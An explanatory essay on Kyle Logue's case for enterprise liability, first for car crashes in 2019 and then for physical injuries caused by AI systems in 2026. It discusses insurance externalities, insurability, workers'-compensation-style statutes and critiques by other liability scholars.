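# Kyle Logue's case for enterprise liability, from automakers to AI

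## Why Logue would make carmakers pay for every crash

Enterprise liability is a rule that makes a business pay for all injuries from the use of its product, without proof of fault or defect. It belongs to tort law, which lets injured people claim money from whoever is responsible for their injuries. American courts mostly apply rules that are more forgiving to businesses, and scholars of law and economics have argued for decades over whether a stricter rule would make products safer. Kyle Logue, who teaches tort and insurance law at the University of Michigan, has defended enterprise liability since 1990. He proposed it for cars in 2019. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* extended his argument to physical injuries from AI systems in March 2026.

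In *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents?*, published in the Cato Institute's magazine, Logue (2019) proposes that anyone who suffers injury or property damage in a crash could recover the loss from the vehicle's maker. The victim would have to prove only that the loss "arose out of the use of" that vehicle. The claim would not depend on whether the maker was careless, the brakes were defective or the driver was drunk. The rule would apply to every vehicle sold after the law took effect, whether a human or a computer was driving. It would replace products liability for cars, lawsuits against careless drivers and the no-fault insurance schemes that some states run. Victims would probably recover only their economic losses, meaning medical bills, lost income and damaged property.

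### The rules it would replace

Under negligence law, a party pays for an injury only if it failed to take reasonable care. Products liability law makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products, but for design and warnings, the test of defect usually resembles negligence. The victim has to show that the maker passed up a safety improvement worth its cost. So when a well-designed car kills someone, its maker usually owes nothing. If the driver was careful too, the victim's family bears whatever losses their insurance doesn't cover.

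Economists who study accidents distinguish two ways a carmaker can reduce them: raising its care level, for example by fitting better brakes, and lowering its activity level, for example by selling fewer cars. The care level is how much a party spends or does to make each use of a product safer. The activity level is how much of the risky activity takes place, which depends on how many products are sold and how much people use them. Even the best-designed car, driven well, will sometimes crash. Residual risk is the expected harm (its size multiplied by its probability) that remains after every precaution worth its cost has been taken.

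In theory, negligence law leads carmakers to choose the right care level. If makers know the law and respond to it rationally, and courts weigh costs and benefits accurately, a maker will adopt every safety measure that costs less than the harm it prevents, because doing so lets it escape liability. Logue accepts this reasoning but denies that these conditions hold. He also argues that even if they did, negligence law would not produce the right activity level.

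### Why negligence falls short

Courts are bad at judging safety trade-offs. To decide properly whether a design was negligent, a court would need to know what each alternative would have cost to build, how many accidents it would have caused, and how many people would have bought it at every possible price. Hanson and Logue (1990), in *The First-Party Insurance Externality*, took this description from the legal scholar Alan Schwartz and concluded that the task is beyond courts' competence. Schwartz noted that manufacturers would struggle with the same calculations. But a manufacturer that pays for its own accidents doesn't have to defend its estimates to a jury, and if they are bad, it loses business to competitors with better ones.

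Judicial errors can lead carmakers to spend too much or too little on safety. A carmaker that expects juries to demand too much will overspend, and will favor features that look good in a courtroom over features that prevent crashes. If courts judge reasonable care by industry custom, carmakers can underspend, since custom may lag behind what is worth doing. Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, expect the difficulty of judging reasonable care to grow with automation. Once driving software is largely uniform and keeps revising itself from road data, it becomes hard to identify a "reasonable alternative design". Enterprise liability doesn't require anyone to identify one. A carmaker considering a new automatic brake compares the cost of the brake with the crash payments it would save.

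The second premise concerns drivers. Lawsuits against careless drivers would lead people to drive with the right amount of care if they knew how much risk each habit adds, understood tort law, bore the costs themselves and reasoned without bias. Logue thinks these assumptions are almost certainly false. The average driver does not know how much texting raises the chance of a crash, and quite possibly underestimates it.

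Drivers who have never heard of tort law still have a reason to be careful, because they do not want to die. Richard Epstein, a legal scholar whom Hanson and Logue quote, made roughly this point in 1982 when he argued that ordinary people do not study liability rules and that the instinct of self-preservation plays a central role in injury cases. This objection weakens Logue's case less than one might expect, because if fear of injury already keeps drivers careful, making carmakers pay instead of drivers would reduce that care only a little.

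Auto insurers might have supplied the incentive that the law does not give drivers. They have decades of claims data, and with telematics (devices that record braking, speed and cornering) they can give discounts for gentle driving and charge by the mile. But Logue argues in the Cato Institute article that auto policies cover only a fraction of what crashes cost. The liability cover that most states require falls far short of the harm from an accident with even one serious injury. Taxpayers and first-party insurance, which covers people's own losses, pay much of the rest. First-party insurance includes health and disability cover, and those insurers do not adjust premiums for how their customers drive.

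The oldest part of Logue's thinking concerns a problem that he and Jon Hanson named the "first-party insurance externality." Health and disability premiums rise to cover product accidents, but insurers do not charge a person more for buying riskier products or using them less carefully. Hanson and Logue compare the insured to diners who have agreed to split the check. Each orders more than he would if he were paying alone, and everyone ends up with a larger bill.

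Hanson and Logue give several reasons why insurers don't simply charge more to people who buy dangerous products, and they explain two with lawnmower examples. In the first, an insurer spends money to learn which of two mowers is more dangerous, then charges owners of that mower more. The manufacturer responds by making the mower safer, and the insurer loses its advantage over its competitors. In the second, an insurer discovers that a $25 pair of goggles prevents $50 of expected injuries. Customers will not buy the goggles unless the insurer gives them more than $25 of the saving, so the insurer keeps less than half the benefit of its discovery. Because the research pays poorly in both cases, insurers do too little of it.

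Cars are an awkward case for the theory because Hanson and Logue suggested in a 1990 footnote that car insurance might sort people by risk reasonably well. Logue's 2019 answer is that auto insurers can do this but bear too little of the loss to have much reason to. Logue also concedes that buying medical care through auto insurers would be expensive. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* raises a related objection to enterprise liability for AI.

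### Too many cars

The last premise would hold even if courts never made a mistake. Under negligence a carmaker does not pay for residual risk, so the price of the car leaves it out, and people buy more cars than they would if the price included it. Hanson and Logue argue that buyers would add the residual risk to the sticker price themselves, and buy the right number of cars, if they knew the risk and had to bear it, but that insurance removes their reason to do so.

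In an invented example, a product is worth $900 to its buyer, costs $500 to make and causes $600 of expected harm for which no court finds fault. An equally useful but safer version costs $700 to make and causes $100 of expected harm. Competition keeps prices at cost, and insurance covers the buyer for any injury.

| | Original version | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | $500 | $700 |
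| Expected harm | $600 | $100 |
| Price under negligence | $500 | $700 |
| Price under enterprise liability | $1,100 | $800 |
| Effect of each sale on society | $200 loss | $100 gain |

Under negligence, the buyer picks the original at $500 and comes out $400 ahead, while other people lose $600 through their premiums and taxes. Under enterprise liability, the maker has to add the $600 to its price. Nobody pays $1,100 for something worth $900, so the safer version sells instead, at $800.

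In this example, an accurate court would find the original design negligent once the safer one was available, since $200 of extra manufacturing cost prevents $500 of harm. The dangerous version therefore stays on sale because of judicial error. If there were no safer version, though, even a perfect court would find no fault, and the product would still sell, with each sale leaving society $200 worse off. Only a rule that charges the maker for residual risk would prevent those sales.

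Logue cites the federal road safety agency's estimate that driver error accounts for roughly 94% of crashes. If fully driverless cars avoid most of these, their makers will have less to pay and can charge less to cover it. The rule would then raise the price of ordinary new cars more than that of driverless ones, which Logue describes as a natural subsidy. This advantage depends entirely on driverless cars being safer, and a maker whose driverless cars crashed more often than human drivers do would pay a penalty instead.

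### How carmakers would influence drivers

Making the carmaker pay does not by itself make drivers more careful. In 1990, Hanson and Logue thought this problem had no solution. A health insurer compensates the careless consumer under negligence, and the manufacturer does so under enterprise liability. Hanson and Logue saw little use in reducing awards to careless victims, because the victims' own insurers would make up the difference. In 2019, Logue is more hopeful, largely because of telematics.

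In the Cato Institute article, Logue describes how carmakers could use contracts to reduce crashes. A carmaker facing the full economic cost of crashes would want to pass some of that cost to auto insurers, which are better at monitoring drivers. With more money at stake, insurers would make more use of their data, charging reckless drivers more and rewarding people who drive less. Carmakers might team up with particular insurers to sell the vehicle and the policy together. They might also prefer leasing to selling, since a lease can let the carmaker take the car back from a driver who stops paying premiums or whom no insurer will cover. Or they might sell to commercial fleets that have the money to pay claims and would rent the cars out or run them as ride-sharing services. Logue claims that carmakers would have both the incentive and the ability to find whatever arrangement reduces crashes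 most cheaply, but he does not predict that leases or ride-sharing would displace private ownership. His claim is plausible, but it depends heavily on contracts that nobody has yet written.

Contracts would also divide the cost among the companies behind the car. The law could extend liability to other firms that help design, make or sell it, and the firms would negotiate their shares. A carmaker might require a sensor supplier to reimburse it for crashes that faulty sensors cause. Logue would have courts enforce these contracts unless they shift the cost to a party that is insolvent or otherwise unable to pay damages. Without this exception, a carmaker could assign its crash costs to a company with no assets and go on ignoring them.

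### A narrower rival

Abraham and Rabin published a competing scheme, Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility, in the same year. It would cover only vehicles that drive themselves without needing a human to take over, and would begin once these made up about a quarter of all registered vehicles. Makers would pay into a fund that compensates bodily injury, including fixed sums for serious pain and suffering, and victims would mostly give up the right to sue. Logue's plan would start at once and include human-driven cars and property damage. Covington's survey of such proposals, *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), also treats it as the broader of the two.

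### What Logue left open

The limit to economic losses fits poorly with the rest of the argument. Logue reports estimates that pain, suffering and other noneconomic harms are more than twice the economic damage from crashes. On those figures a carmaker would pay for less than a third of the harm, and the price of a car would not reflect the rest. Logue gives two reasons for the limit. Hardly anyone sells insurance against pain and suffering, which could mean that consumers do not want to pay for it, and other compensation schemes have made the same political compromise. These are reasonable grounds for limiting compensation, but they do not address deterrence. In 1990 Hanson and Logue had argued that damages for such losses clearly improve manufacturers' incentives.

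Logue lists other gaps himself. He does not settle whether a maker's responsibility should last for the vehicle's useful life or for a fixed period, perhaps ten years, nor who would pay for crashes after that. He is unsure how the scheme would fit with state laws that require drivers to carry insurance, or how a state would keep a driver off the road once an insurer had canceled the policy. Older cars are a harder problem. If the law exempted them, only new cars would include the cost of accidents in their price, which would give people a reason to keep old vehicles with fewer safety features. Higher prices would also be hardest on low-income families, for whom owning a car can be a way to move up economically.

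The largest gap in Logue's case is the lack of evidence that enterprise liability reduces crashes in practice as well as in theory. He calls the plan a rough outline and says that someone would need to find out whether it does. His premises about courts, drivers and insurers give grounds to expect some improvement, but they do not show how large it would be or whether it would justify the higher price of a car.

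## Which AI harms meet Logue's three conditions

The case for holding carmakers liable rests on facts about courts, drivers and insurers that could also hold for other products. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (March 2026), Logue turned those facts into a general test and applied it to artificial intelligence. The result depends on the type of harm. He would make manufacturers and deployers pay for every physical injury arising out of the use of autonomous vehicles, medical AI and robots, whoever was at fault. The manufacturer is the AI's developer, and the deployer is the company that puts it to use, such as a hospital or a robotaxi operator. Logue would hold providers of financial and legal AI liable for bad work but not for every loss.

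Enterprise liability is justified, on his account, when three conditions hold:

1. The AI enterprise is the cheapest deterrable cost avoider, meaning the party that can reduce harm at least cost and that will in fact respond to having to pay for it.
2. Consumers are systematically undeterrable, both because of cognitive biases and because their health and disability insurers do not adjust premiums for the AI products they use.
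3. The residual risk is idiosyncratic and insurable, so it is reasonable to make the enterprise include cover for it in the price.

Logue argues that when all three conditions hold, enterprise liability can deter harm better than negligence, spread risk more fairly and give companies more reason to invent safer products. His test would apply to any product or service that causes physical harm, not just AI.

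### What the conditions add to the argument about cars

The word "deterrable" matters because liability prevents accidents only if the party charged responds to it. Guido Calabresi, whom Hanson and Logue credit with founding this line of thought, argued that accident law should minimize the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. That suggests charging whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply, which is often the user. A driver, for example, can avoid some crashes at no cost by putting down a phone. But if drivers don't respond to the threat of paying, it is better to charge a company that will, even if its precautions cost more. The 2019 proposal relied on the same contrast between carmakers, who know the law, and drivers, who mostly don't.

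The claim that consumers are undeterrable combines two of the 2019 premises, that people misjudge risk and that insurers pay for much of the harm. Because of that insurance, Hanson and Logue wanted a liability rule that no contract could waive. A customer whose health insurer will pay for an injury loses little by giving up the right to compensation in return for a lower price. The argument is stronger for software than it was for lawnmowers, because software companies routinely ask users to accept long terms of service that few people read.

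Many of the people AI might injure are not its customers, such as pedestrians hit by robotaxis and patients, who rarely choose their hospital's diagnostic software. Hanson and Logue assumed for simplicity that only purchasers get hurt, citing an insurance industry study in which bystanders received less than 14% of the money paid on larger claims. They added that enterprise liability was uncontroversially efficient for injuries to bystanders. If so, the case for enterprise liability depends least on their argument about consumers where AI mostly injures bystanders.

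The insurability condition is the newest part of the test. In the Cato Institute article, Logue said only that carmakers were in the best position to reduce accident costs and insure them. In 1990, he and Hanson had been more cautious and concluded that only evidence could settle whether manufacturers or first-party insurers spread product risk better. Insurability was easy to overlook with cars because crashes mostly happen one at a time. This makes the risk idiosyncratic, meaning that one person's loss is little evidence of whether the next person will suffer one too.

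Suppose 10,000 customers each face an independent 1% chance per year of a $100,000 injury. The seller can expect about 100 injuries a year, costing $10 million, and in 19 years out of 20 the number will fall between roughly 80 and 120. The seller can cover this cost by adding $1,000 to each customer's price, plus a margin for bad years. With more customers, the yearly swings become smaller relative to the total.

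Now suppose that the 1% chance is of a single event that would cost each of the 10,000 customers $100,000. The average annual cost is still $10 million, but the seller pays nothing in most years and $1 billion when the event happens. A year of $1,000 charges would leave it $990 million short, and more customers would increase the shortfall.

The argument needs all three conditions. Making a company pay for harm it cannot reduce provides insurance but doesn't make anything safer. If consumers did respond to accident costs, removing those costs would make them less careful. And a company that must cover a risk it cannot pool will price itself out of the market or go bankrupt when the loss occurs, leaving the victims unpaid.

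### Vehicles and medical AI

Autonomous vehicles fit the test better than the human-driven cars in the 2019 proposal, which relied awkwardly on carmakers to influence drivers through leases and insurance contracts. In a robotaxi, the developer controls the software, the operator controls the maintenance and routes, and the passenger, who does none of the driving, can do little beyond fastening a seat belt.

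Shared software makes the crashes less independent of one another. A bad update can reach a whole fleet overnight, whereas human drivers do not all acquire the same fault at once. This risk is still easier to control than a market crash, because the company can test the update first and take the vehicles off the road if something goes wrong. But an insurer would have to allow for the shared risk, and Logue's label "idiosyncratic" describes a fleet's crashes less accurately than those of ordinary drivers.

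Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing liability policies cover much of it without mentioning AI. Abraham and Sharkey expect policies written expressly for AI to grow as cyber insurance did, from a small start to a $16.6 billion business in the United States, though they acknowledge that only "tiny bits" of express AI cover exist so far. In one encouraging medical example, Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance for the system and has accepted liability for injuries arising from it. Abraham and Sharkey also recommend analyzing bodily injury and property damage separately from other AI losses, which is close to the distinction Logue draws.

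Causation is generally harder to establish for medical AI than for cars. After a crash, it is usually obvious that the injury arose out of the use of a vehicle. A patient who dies after an AI system misreads a scan was already ill and might have died anyway. Logue's rule would spare the family from proving fault, but someone would still have to decide whether the misreading or the disease caused the death.

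Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, builds an economic model of this problem for AI that acts as a doctor. The key factor in the model is the medical record available to a court or insurer, including the AI's inputs, warnings and prescriptions and the patient's outcome. If the record separates errors the AI could have avoided from the natural course of the disease and from patients' failure to follow instructions, strong liability for the AI's faults produces the right incentives. But developers can design both the record and the treatment advice with future lawsuits in mind. Chan finds no single rule that suits every case. Under Logue's proposal, a loose reading of "arising out of" could make a hospital liable for its patients' illnesses. The hospital would then have a reason to keep AI away from the sickest patients, even where AI helped them most.

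### Why investment advice fails

Logue accepts that an AI developer or adviser may well be the cheapest cost avoider for careless investment advice and botched trades. The problem is the risk that remains even when the adviser acts properly. If a robo-adviser (an automated investment service) puts 50,000 clients into sensible stock funds and the market drops by 30%, they all lose money at once. Logue describes this market risk as systematic, correlated and uninsurable, and enterprise liability would make AI advisers insure clients against it even though they cannot control it.

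Investors can buy options that pay out when the market falls, so "uninsurable" is a little too strong. But this protection is expensive, because the seller of the option takes on the loss and pooling many clients does not reduce it. An adviser that had to include the protection would be selling a safer product with a lower return than many clients want.

The condition about consumers also seems weakly met here, although Logue bases his conclusion on market risk. Health and disability insurers do not cover investment losses. Investors bear most of these losses themselves, which gives them a reason for caution that the buyer of a dangerous lawnmower lacks. They may still be overconfident or chase rising prices, so the argument about bias still applies, but the argument about insurance does not.

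Logue would leave financial and legal AI under existing tort and fiduciary principles. These include a heightened duty of care, which is still a negligence rule but demands more than ordinary carefulness, and the fiduciary duty of loyalty, which requires putting the client's interests first. For registered investment advisers in the United States, *Robo-Advisers and the Fiduciary Duty* (2017) divides the federal "best interest" standard into disclosing conflicts of interest, seeking the lowest-cost execution of trades, and giving recommendations that have a reasonable basis in the client's finances. Professionals who use software still owe such duties. According to *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, a trustee who uses AI tools to manage investments keeps the ultimate fiduciary responsibility.

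The remaining rule is strict liability for execution failures. If a client tells the system to sell 100 shares and it sells 1,000, the provider pays for the resulting loss even if it took every reasonable precaution. The client has to show that the trade went wrong but not that anyone was careless. This rule follows from Logue's reasoning about risk. Although the losses are financial, most execution errors are separate accidents, like car crashes, rather than losses that hit many clients at once, as in a market crash. They are also within the provider's control, and the provider can spread their cost across its clients.

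### Legal drafting is a harder case

Logue treats legal AI the same way, but market risk does not explain why. A badly drafted will harms one family, and a missed filing deadline harms one client. These losses do not all occur together when stock prices fall.

*When the Tool Breaks* (Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) describes a case from April 2026 in which a court-appointed lawyer admitted on appeal that CoCounsel, a legal research platform owned by Thomson Reuters, had fabricated quotations and misrepresented what earlier cases held. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit removed the lawyer from the case and denied him payment. His client, who could not afford a lawyer, lost continuity of counsel. Nobody named Thomson Reuters in any proceeding, although Litle and colleagues note that it had marketed the product as reliable. The harm was idiosyncratic, and Thomson Reuters was surely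 well placed to reduce it.

Other reasons could still justify keeping enterprise liability away from legal work. The buyer of a research tool is often a lawyer, who can check quotations and faces sanctions for failing to, so the law can deter careless use. Loss is also hard to define. In most lawsuits one side loses however good the drafting was, and a rule that covered every bad outcome would make the vendor pay for weak cases. Logue's phrase about outcomes that advisers cannot control fits this problem better than his phrase about market risk. Neither reason applies well when someone uses an AI system to write a will without a lawyer and the will turns out to be invalid.

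Some legal losses would be correlated. If a popular system put the same clause into 100,000 contracts and a court then refused to enforce it, the claims would arrive all at once. But this risk comes from relying on one widely used drafting system, and the developer could reduce it.

Strict liability for execution failures might cover some of the remaining cases. A fabricated quotation looks more like a botched trade than a poor judgment about strategy, and a court could treat it that way. The important distinction would then be between errors in carrying out a task and disappointing results from doing it properly. For legal AI, that distinction seems easier to defend than an appeal to the market.

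### The compensation statute

For physical harms, Logue sketches a federal statute modeled on workers' compensation, which gives employees benefits for injuries at work without requiring them to prove that the employer was negligent. In exchange, employees generally give up the right to sue the employer. Abraham and Rabin drew on the same precedent for automated vehicles, observing that workers' compensation has flaws but that nobody much wants to return to tort.

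Logue's version would pay scheduled benefits, with amounts fixed in advance for particular kinds of injury. Administrators would decide claims in place of judges and juries. The statute would also preempt, or displace, all state tort claims for the harms it covers. Injured people would receive more predictable payments but could no longer seek a large jury award.

Federal law already blocks some lawsuits over medical devices, but on worse terms for patients, who receive no benefit in exchange. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients could not bring state claims challenging the safety of a device that had passed premarket approval, the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. Most AI devices have reached the market through lighter reviews, so this protection does not cover their makers in the same way.

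The statute would pay for nonpecuniary losses such as pain and suffering, while the 2019 plan for cars would probably have covered only economic losses. This fixes the largest inconsistency in the earlier proposal. Paying for these losses according to a schedule gives manufacturers some reason to prevent them without asking a jury to value each person's pain.

The other change makes deployers liable from the start. The 2019 plan treated a company that operates a fleet mainly as the carmaker's customer.

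Developers' incentives would depend heavily on the figures in the schedule. If it valued a lost hand at half the real harm, developers would spend on preventing lost hands as though they mattered half as much. Whoever wrote the schedule would therefore take over part of the job that Logue thinks courts do badly, though it would be the easier part, since valuing an injury does not require comparing alternative designs.

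### What courts could do without a statute

Logue says that if Congress does nothing, the three conditions still give common-law courts a principled basis for moving step by step toward enterprise liability in particular contexts, and for refusing to where the conditions weigh against it. American courts made a comparable move in the 1960s, when they began to hold sellers strictly liable for defective products without waiting for legislatures. An obvious step now would be to treat medical software as a product. Most courts have been reluctant to do this because they see the software as only advising a doctor, who makes the decision.

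Logue trusts judges with this decision even though he argues that they are bad at weighing costs and benefits. This task is smaller because a court would decide once, for a whole category such as robotaxis, who can reduce the risk and who can insure it. It would not have to decide in every lawsuit whether a slightly different design would have been worth its cost. However, judges could not create a schedule of benefits or a claims agency, and state courts could reach different answers about the same system.

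### A surgical robot in a hospital

Naming both developers and deployers leaves open how they should divide liability. When one company builds a surgical robot and a hospital operates it, the developer can improve the control software, the instruments and the warnings. The hospital decides which operations to use the robot for, trains the surgeons and maintains the machine. Current lawsuits roughly match this division of responsibilities. Telecare Aware's *Another icy bucket*, summarizing a study of such claims, describes patients suing doctors and hospitals over negligent use, installation and maintenance, and suing developers over defects in manufacturing, design and warnings.

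Suppose injuries from the robot cost an average of $400,000 a year at one hospital. Better force sensors would cost the developer $50,000 a year and prevent $150,000 of harm. Extra training would cost the hospital $60,000 and prevent $100,000 of harm. If only the developer were liable, it would fit the sensors and could offer the hospital an $80,000 discount for completing the training, which would leave each $20,000 better off. If the hospital were liable instead, it would train its surgeons and pay the developer to fit the sensors. Either way, both precautions would be taken, and the remaining $150,000 of residual risk would be included in the price of robotic surgery.

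This result depends on both companies being able to pay. Suppose the developer is a start-up with few assets, and it promises to cover every injury in return for a higher price. If the hospital still has to pay patients when the developer can't, it will want evidence that the developer can keep its promise. If the contract also frees the hospital from patients' claims, the arrangement fails because the hospital has nothing at stake, the developer can lose only its few assets, and an injured patient may get nothing. Such a developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court could award, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it.

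Logue's 2019 exception for contracts that shift costs to a party unable to pay would deal with this case. Compulsory insurance is another remedy. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares it to the insurance drivers must carry, and notes that requiring it of developers or deployers could guarantee victims a minimum level of protection. But to deter harm, the premiums would have to rise with the risk. A flat premium would recreate the problem that Hanson and Logue found in health insurance, this time among AI companies.

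Contracts also work badly when buyers cannot evaluate what they are buying. Price and Cohen (2024) start from this problem in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*. Medical AI is complex and opaque, and it is subject to what they call contextual bias, meaning that the same system can perform well in one hospital and poorly in another. They propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within the hospital system, provided that hospitals have the information they need to adapt and monitor the AI. If a developer keeps that information secret, they would shift liability to the developer. Monitoring has to continue after the purchase because the latest and most powerful medical systems are adaptive as well as opaque (Sundholm 2025).

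Price and Cohen also call their proposal "enterprise liability", but they mean something narrower than Logue does. Their rule makes the institution liable only for injuries caused by negligence within the institution. If a well-made robot punctures an artery even though the staff used it carefully, the patient would recover under Logue's rule but not under theirs. Their rule would also give the hospital no reason to consider such injuries when deciding how many robotic operations to perform.

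Their proposal is stronger on the question Logue's leaves to bargaining. A hospital that cannot find out how often a robot fails on patients like its own is not the cheapest avoider of those failures, and a contract cannot change that until the developer discloses the data. The information rule could also work inside a no-fault scheme. The patient would be paid in every case, and a developer that withheld its performance data would bear the cost of the injuries the hospital could not foresee.

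## How scholars of AI liability have answered

Scholars of AI liability have written a good deal about enterprise liability, but direct replies to either of Logue's proposals are hard to find. Two articles that list earlier work on self-driving cars leave him out. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence law for general-purpose AI models and cites Mark Geistfeld and Abraham and Rabin in a footnote of examples on driverless cars, but not Logue. Abraham and Rabin discussed five earlier writers who favored liability without proof of a defect, but not Logue. Their article came out in the same year as his proposal, so they may not have seen it.

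One of those five was Omri Ben-Shahar, who argued in *Forbes* in 2016 that liability would not discourage companies from making driverless cars, because they would build its cost into the price. Ben-Shahar also wrote *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) with Logue, about how insurers can do some of the work of safety regulators. That article concerns what insurers do once somebody is liable, so citing it should not count as a response to Logue's views on who should be liable. Some writers on AI insurance cite other scholars even on insurers as regulators. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), for example, cite Shauhin Talesh and Tom Baker in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*.

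Some scholars have made proposals similar to Logue's without responding to his. In *The End of Accidents*, Wansley (2021) would make companies that develop autonomous vehicles responsible for every crash in which their vehicle touches another vehicle, a person or property, regardless of who caused it. He cites road data indicating that the most advanced vehicles rarely cause crashes but often fail to avoid preventable ones caused by other people's mistakes. He argues that a company has no reason to build a car that can avoid careless drivers if their carelessness excuses it from liability. Logue's rule would create the same incentive as Wansley's and extend it to the makers of ordinary cars.

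The two articles from 2026 that bear most on Logue's argument are Geistfeld's, which contains a serious objection to his plan, and *Untangling AI Liability*, by Abraham and Sharkey, which offers a different way of sorting AI harms. Neither is a reply to Logue's 2026 article, which dates from March 2. Geistfeld's draft dates from February 2 and Abraham and Sharkey's article from February 23.

### Paying twice for the same injury

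Geistfeld teaches at New York University School of Law and, as Reporter, is responsible for drafting the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors whose statements of tort law American courts often follow. His views could reach judges well before Congress takes up a statute like Logue's.

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld starts from a common argument for strict enterprise liability. AI decisions are opaque, so victims will usually be unable to prove negligence or a defect. Many scholars conclude that businesses distributing AI should have to pay for the injuries it causes even without such proof. Those businesses would then have reason to take proper precautions, and their liability insurance would compensate the victims.

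Geistfeld objects that this argument ignores the cost of compensation. Many injured people already have health insurance that pays their medical bills. When a company's liability insurer pays for the same injury, the public pays twice to insure the same loss, once through health premiums and again through the price of the product. Negligence law limits this overlap to cases in which the victim can prove fault, while strict enterprise liability would extend it to every injury. Geistfeld argues that the stricter rule would therefore leave the people it is supposed to protect worse off unless the gain in safety exceeded the extra cost of insuring them.

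Logue and Geistfeld both start from the fact that most people carry insurance against their own injuries. Logue concludes that this insurance leaves consumers with too little reason to avoid dangerous products, so he would move the cost of injuries to the company. Geistfeld concludes that insurance already pays for the injuries, and that moving the cost would add a more expensive kind of insurance on top. These positions are compatible, since health insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful and still be the cheaper way to pay a hospital bill. The two scholars disagree about whether preventing more injuries is worth the extra expense.

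### What the objection is worth in dollars

As a hypothetical example, suppose AI products cause $100 of injuries under negligence law, and some kind of insurance pays for all of them. Suppose also that liability insurance costs $1.50 in premiums for each dollar that reaches a victim, because premiums also cover lawyers, investigations and disputes, while health insurance costs $1.15.

Under negligence, victims can prove fault for $20 of the $100 in injuries. Paying for that $20 through liability insurance costs $30, and paying for the other $80 through health insurance costs $92, for a total of $122. Under enterprise liability, companies take more care and injuries fall to $90, but liability insurance covers all of them at a cost of $135, which leaves the public $13 worse off. Injuries would have to fall to about $81 for the rule to break even, and further if the new precautions cost anything.

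An administrative scheme changes the result. If a claims agency could deliver each dollar of compensation for $1.20, paying for $90 of injuries would cost $108, which is $14 less than negligence. The scheme would then be slightly cheaper than negligence even if it prevented no injuries.

These totals are based on only one insurer handling each injury. In practice, the health insurer usually pays the hospital first and may recover its money when the victim wins compensation. If it does, the public still pays the insurer's 15 cents of administrative costs, and if it doesn't, the victim is compensated twice.

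| | One insurer pays | Health insurer pays, then recovers its money | Victim collects twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, $100 of injuries | $122.00 | $125.00 | $145.00 |
| Enterprise liability in court, $90 of injuries | $135.00 | $148.50 | $238.50 |
| Administrative scheme, $90 of injuries | $108.00 | $121.50 | $211.50 |

Double payment makes the objection much stronger. If every compensated victim collected twice, injuries would have to fall to about $55 before enterprise liability in court broke even, and the administrative scheme would also do worse than negligence. The waste is somewhat smaller than the last column shows, since the second payment goes to injured people. But they receive $180 for $90 of injuries, and few customers would buy that much insurance if it were not included in the price of a robotaxi ride.

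The weakest assumption in the example is that a claim costs as much to settle under enterprise liability as under negligence. A victim who doesn't have to prove fault needs fewer experts and less of a lawyer's time. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) favors private insurance over no-fault liability for unexpected AI losses, but concedes that strict liability for physical harm might be desirable because it would reduce litigation costs. If enterprise liability could deliver a dollar to victims for less than about $1.36, it would beat negligence in the first column without any agency.

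The available evidence suggests that this would be close. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1991 study by the research organization RAND, which estimated that a true no-fault system for car accidents would reduce transaction costs from 33% to 26%. If those are shares of total spending, a dollar of compensation costs about $1.49 under tort law and $1.35 under no-fault. An agency that cost $1.35 per dollar of compensation would bring the scheme's total in the first column to $121.50, almost exactly the same as under negligence. The study suggests that $1.20 is optimistic, but it is 35 years old and concerns human drivers, so it can't settle the matter for robots or medical software.

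### Who should pay the hospital first

Abraham and Rabin addressed the double-payment problem in their own manufacturer-funded scheme by making the fund primarily responsible for medical bills and lost wages. A health insurer or employer that has already paid gets its money back. Abraham and Rabin rejected the easiest arrangement, in which health insurance would pay first and the fund would cover the rest, because makers would then escape much of the cost of injuries and lose much of the incentive to prevent them.

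Such reimbursement works badly in ordinary lawsuits. The health insurer has to track its customer's claim and demand repayment while there is still money to collect. Most cases also settle for less than the full loss, and courts disagree about how much of a partial settlement the insurer should get. Abraham and Rabin expect these difficulties mostly to disappear under their scheme, because it would pay medical bills and lost wages in full up to a ceiling of $1 million, and the victim's own auto insurer would process the claim and could pass the money on. They would still have victims pay small deductibles, because workers' compensation and no-fault car insurance have controlled medical costs poorly.

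Logue's compensation statute could use the same arrangement. Geistfeld's objection applies more strongly to Logue's suggestion that courts move toward enterprise liability on their own, because courts would extend liability while keeping the expensive litigation and the messy reimbursement. A judge who accepted both arguments would have good reason to wait for Congress.

The objection is also weaker for some losses than for others. Health insurance covers medical bills, but few people have enough disability insurance to replace years of lost wages. Abraham and Rabin say Americans are underinsured for long-term disability, which they estimate is about as likely as death at any given age. Enterprise liability would often provide the wage insurance that people lack. Health insurance also does not cover pain and suffering, so Logue's scheduled benefits for it would not duplicate that coverage,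 though they would still add to prices.

*Law Proofing the Future* observes that private insurance is already well established for car accidents and medical expenses. This is a fair point about compensation, but it does not address Logue's concern about deterrence.

### Different rules for different uses

Geistfeld disputes the conclusion that scholars draw from AI's opacity, while Abraham and Sharkey reject the premise that opacity will defeat most claims. They argue that courts can decide many AI cases without knowing what happened inside the model, because much of tort law judges conduct and results. A court can ask, for example, whether a company acted reasonably in releasing a system or whether a product's design was defective. Abraham and Sharkey apply this argument to self-driving cars, chatbots, and some intentional wrongs, such as defamation.

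If they are right, the common argument for strict liability is much weaker. Logue's argument depends less on opacity, since his complaints about courts' competence and about residual risk would apply even to a perfectly transparent system.

This position is easier to reconcile than it may seem with Abraham's 2019 article with Rabin, which said that the law of product defects would become anachronistic for automated vehicles. Abraham and Rabin meant their scheme for a later period, while Abraham and Sharkey describe today's disputes about self-driving cars as first-generation cases.

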